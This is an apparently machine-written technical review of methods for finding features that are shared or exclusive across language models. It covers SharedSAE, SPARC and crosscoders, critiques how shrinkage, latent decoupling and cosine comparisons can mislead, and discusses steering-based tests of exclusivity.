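The two figures in SPARC's drop from 34 to 0 cover different latents, so the drop doesn't show that joint selection created all of its agreement. Joint selection used about 7,600 of SPARC's 32,768 latents. When the models selected alone, Gemma used about the same number, while the other three used 23,000 to 31,000. Pairs that include Gemma are compared only on the common core, and their overlap is still 32 to 34. The other pairs include thousands of rarely used latents, whose median overlap is 0. Those latents probably had little training, since joint selection seldom picked them.

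On the core, joint selection barely changed the overlap but inflated the correlation, which was 0.94 with joint selection and 0.74 to 0.77 for the Gemma pairs when each model selected on its own. A fairer comparison uses the 13,065 most active latents from each method. When each model selected on its own, the overlap was 33 for SharedSAE, 28 for Universal SAE, 19 for SPARC and 13 for separate SAEs.

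SharedSAE's 0.79 is slightly above the 0.77 between two separate SAEs of the same model because joint training removes much of the disagreement that separate SAE training creates. The 0.77 is therefore not a ceiling for jointly trained SAEs, and exceeding it does not mean that different models are more alike than a model is to itself.

SPARC's original experiments show how much the shared selection contributes. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues took the 50 images that activated each latent most in each model and measured how far their labels overlapped:

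| | With cross-reconstruction | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Shared selection | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Separate selection | 0.26 | 0.17 |

The selection matters far more than the loss. However, the test uses activations after selection, so when the models share a selection, each latent's top images come from nearly the same pool in every model. This guarantees some agreement between the models, which accounts for part of the difference between the rows.

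### Agreement that the loss rewards

Selecting latents separately for each model does not undo the effect of training them together, because the cross-reconstruction loss rewards a latent in model X for firing when it helps to reconstruct model Y. When Ognev and colleagues removed this part of the loss in an earlier, smaller experiment, the median correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.70, and the overlap across all four models fell from 20 to 10. Each model's reconstruction from its own activations hardly changed.

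The remaining agreement cannot come entirely from the training. When model X encodes alone, its encoder receives only X's activations, so X must contain some information about when the latent fires in Y. But that information can be about a related topic, as with the alignment map that linked wine to France. Training can lower the loss by making X's encoder fire Y's France latent on text about wine, even if X has no feature for France.

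The reward does not guarantee agreement, though. Universal SAE also trains each model's activations to reconstruct those of the other models, but the version Ognev and colleagues built for language models had a median correlation of 0.00.

#### The authors' replies

Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that the training optimises two of their three criteria for sharedness, namely which latents the models select and how strongly they fire. Besides the shuffled baselines and the comparison of decoder directions, they offer several further tests:

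- **New text.** On Wikipedia, which they did not use to train the dictionary, the median correlation was 0.72 with each model selecting alone. This makes it unlikely that the encoders merely memorised the training text. A learned association between wine and France would survive the change, however.
- **Free maps.** They fitted maps that could predict each latent in one model from all the latents in another. These explained 66 to 70% of the variance, compared with 69 to 74% when each latent was predicted only from the latent with the same number. The pairing by number is therefore about as good as any linear alternative, whatever produced it.
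- **Planted concepts.** They created three artificial models from 512 known concepts. The shared dictionary recovered the concepts as well as separate SAEs with free matching did. This shows that sharing need not lose concepts, but not whether it invents a counterpart for a concept that only one model has.

They also encoded one model's activations into the shared latents, decoded those into a second model's activation space, and ran the rest of the second model on the result. Its prediction score was 0.94, on a scale where 0 means replacing every vector with the average and 1 means leaving the model untouched. The score was 0.95 to 0.97 when the latents came from the second model's own activations. The shared latents thus carry most of the information the second model uses for prediction, although its predictions moved about twice as far from the original ones as they did with its own activations.

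#### Adding a model to a frozen dictionary

Ognev and colleagues tested models that had no part in creating the dictionary, and they consider this test immune to the objection. They froze the dictionary and trained only an encoder and a decoder for each new model. They first did this with the four original models, leaving out each in turn and adding it later. The median correlation was 0.785, the same as when all four trained together, and the new model's reconstruction explained 98% as much variance as its own SAE did.

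The method also worked for Qwen3.5-2B, in which three of every four blocks use a different form of attention, and for Hunyuan-1.8B, which is from another developer and came out after the dictionary was trained. For a further-trained version of Llama-3.2-1B, the reconstruction was as good as that of the model's own SAE.

This is better evidence than the original training provides. The existing latents could not change to suit the new model, so its activations must be describable using latents learned without it. But at least half of the time, the new encoder still trains on latents that the original models select. This rewards it for following their selections, so the wine and France problem can occur here too.

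The correlations give another reason for caution. They were 0.784 for Qwen3.5 and 0.786 for the further-trained Llama, whose base version was already in the dictionary. A measure of how much two models have in common might be expected to differ more between these two models. They may really be equally compatible, or the procedure may largely determine the result. Adding an untrained network to the frozen dictionary would help distinguish these explanations. If it also reached a high correlation, a high correlation in this test would be weak evidence about learned features.

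### Shared features that look exclusive

Crosscoders with a penalty on total activation, like the one for Claude 3 Sonnet, can misclassify features that both models have. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways this happens.

The first is complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature adds a vector of length 5 to the chat model and one of length 1 to the base model whenever it is present. For a true length $b$, the crosscoder chooses the length $m$ that minimises

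$$(b - m)^2 + \lambda m$$

The solution is $m = b - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 2$, the lengths become 4 and 0, so the feature looks exclusive to the chat model, although the base model has it too.

The second is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents one shared feature with separate latents for the two models. If the feature has activation $f$ and its direction in each model has length 1, a single shared latent adds $f(1 + 1) = 2f$ to the penalty. Two exclusive latents that fire on the same text add $f + f$, which is also $2f$, so the penalty doesn't favor the shared latent. A limit on the number of active latents does favor it, because it counts as one active latent instead of two.

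To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues measure how much of an apparently exclusive latent is present in each model's activations. They find the multiple of the latent's contribution that best fits those activations:

$$\beta = \frac{\sum_x f(x)\,\langle d^{\text{chat}}, h(x)\rangle}{\lVert d^{\text{chat}}\rVert^2 \sum_x f(x)^2}$$

They compute $\beta$ for the base model and divide it by $\beta$ for the chat model. A ratio near 0 is evidence that the latent is exclusive to the chat model, while a ratio near 1 means the latent is equally present in both. Computing the ratio separately for what the crosscoder reconstructs and what it misses shows which of the two errors occurred.

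In Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, a crosscoder with the activation penalty found 3,176 latents exclusive to the chat model, but most of them failed the test. A crosscoder that instead used the BatchTopK rule to limit the number of active latents largely avoided both errors.

Minder and colleagues then added the supposedly exclusive latents to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's later layers. With BatchTopK, the half that looked most exclusive closed 50% of the gap to the chat model over the first few tokens of a response, compared with 6% for the other half. With the activation penalty, the latents that looked most exclusive closed no more of the gap than the rest. The clear three-way split in Claude 3 Sonnet may therefore come partly from the training loss, and the count of four to five thousand exclusive latents per model is unreliable.

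This test applies the chat model's direction directly to the base model's activations, so it works only if the chat model was fine-tuned from the base model and the two still share an internal space. It would make no sense for two models trained independently.

### Exclusive features that look shared

The opposite error, treating a feature specific to one model as shared, is also common. A latent that helps reconstruct both models reduces the loss more than one that helps with only one, so training favours shared latents. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares a standard crosscoder to a bilingual dictionary that must translate every word. Such a dictionary pairs the French "dépaysement", the feeling of being in a foreign country, with "disorientation".

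The length of a latent's direction is also a generous test of whether a model has the feature. Considered alone, without an activation penalty, a latent's best direction in model Y is

$$d^Y = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(f, h_Y)}{\operatorname{var}(f)}$$

A latent's direction in Y is zero only if nothing in Y varies with the latent. A feature that exists only in model X therefore gets a direction in Y whenever Y represents something that tends to occur with it. An activation penalty would remove many of these weak directions along with the genuine ones, so avoiding shrinkage may make false sharing more likely.

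Jiralerspong and Bricken found that a standard crosscoder rarely isolated exclusive latents when they compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B. They scored each latent by dividing the length of its direction in Llama by the sum of its lengths in both models, so 1 means exclusive to Llama and 0 means exclusive to Qwen. Even the 500 highest-scoring latents averaged only 0.89, and the 500 lowest-scoring averaged 0.17.

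A dedicated feature crosscoder reserves some latents for each model and prevents them from reconstructing the other model's activations. In artificial data with 2,048 concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, it recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder but usually produced more false positives. The researcher chooses how many latents to reserve before training, so that number doesn't show how many features are exclusive to each model.

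#### Testing exclusivity by steering

Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the exclusive latents with a method that does not depend on the crosscoder:

1. Fit an alignment map between the two models' activations.
2. Use it to carry the latent's direction into the other model.
3. Steer each model with its own version of the direction.
4. Have a language model rate the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5, and subtract the rating from 6.

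A score of 5 means the effect did not transfer. Reserved latents scored 5 more often than the standard crosscoder's most exclusive latents, many of which scored 1.

A failed transfer is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the map between the models may have caused the failure. Chen and colleagues found that steering vectors for some languages failed to transfer even between two Gemma models, which presumably both represent those languages. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore claim only that the representation is exclusive to one model. Llama may well contain information about a concept even if only Qwen has a distinct direction for it.

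The most convincing exclusive latent was one in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Amplifying it produced pro-government text, and suppressing it made the model answer questions about Tiananmen Square. It appeared in all five training runs, which varied the random seed and the number of reserved latents. A latent in Llama for American exceptionalism appeared in four runs, and latents for narrower Chinese political positions appeared in two or three.

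Most of the exclusive latents did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour, so Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the method to find candidates to test. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues had already found that exclusive latents tend to fire often and respond to several unrelated things.

SharedSAE is likely to have the same bias towards sharing. Ognev and colleagues looked for exclusive latents by removing the selection step and checking whether the other models responded at all. Of 66 candidates, 41 were shared and only 24 responded in a single model. Those 24 make up 0.07% of the dictionary, but the loss gives such latents little chance to form. Features that only one model has could instead be in the roughly 20% of the variance that the dictionary does not explain.

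### Cosines between independently trained models

Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, argue on different grounds that crosscoders overestimate sharing. They trained two five-layer language models on the same billion tokens, one an ordinary dense transformer and the other a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its MLPs. A standard crosscoder classified many latents as shared even though each latent's directions in the two models had a cosine near zero. The researchers infer that these latents were not really shared.

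A low cosine between latents from independently trained models doesn't show that the latents differ, because the models have unrelated axes and even matching latents should have cosines near zero. Cosines were informative for Claude 3 Sonnet because fine-tuning starts from the base model's space. Almost all the latents shared by the base and fine-tuned models had similar directions in both. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the few thousand exceptions are concepts that the fine-tuned model uses in a new way.

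To correct the supposed error, Chaudhari and colleagues forced some latents to have the same direction in both models, so those latents had a cosine near 1 by construction. The constraint is also a poor fit for independently trained models. Some of the other shared latents had a cosine near −1, which the paper does not explain. Between unrelated spaces, a cosine near −1 would be as surprising as one near 1.

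The resulting crosscoder had 3,226 latents exclusive to the dense model, 910 exclusive to the mixture of experts and 18,940 shared. Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that the mixture of experts learns fewer unique features. But the lengths no longer formed three clear groups, so these counts depend on both the forced directions and where the researchers drew the boundaries.

Sharing may still be overestimated in this case, which a researcher could test using activations. A crosscoder adds the two models' contributions to each latent before applying the ReLU, so a researcher can compute them separately and correlate them over a text. If a latent's contributions from the dense model and the mixture of experts rise and fall together, both models carry information about when it should fire. If one contribution is flat or unrelated to the other, only the other model drives the latent, however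 long the latent's two directions are.
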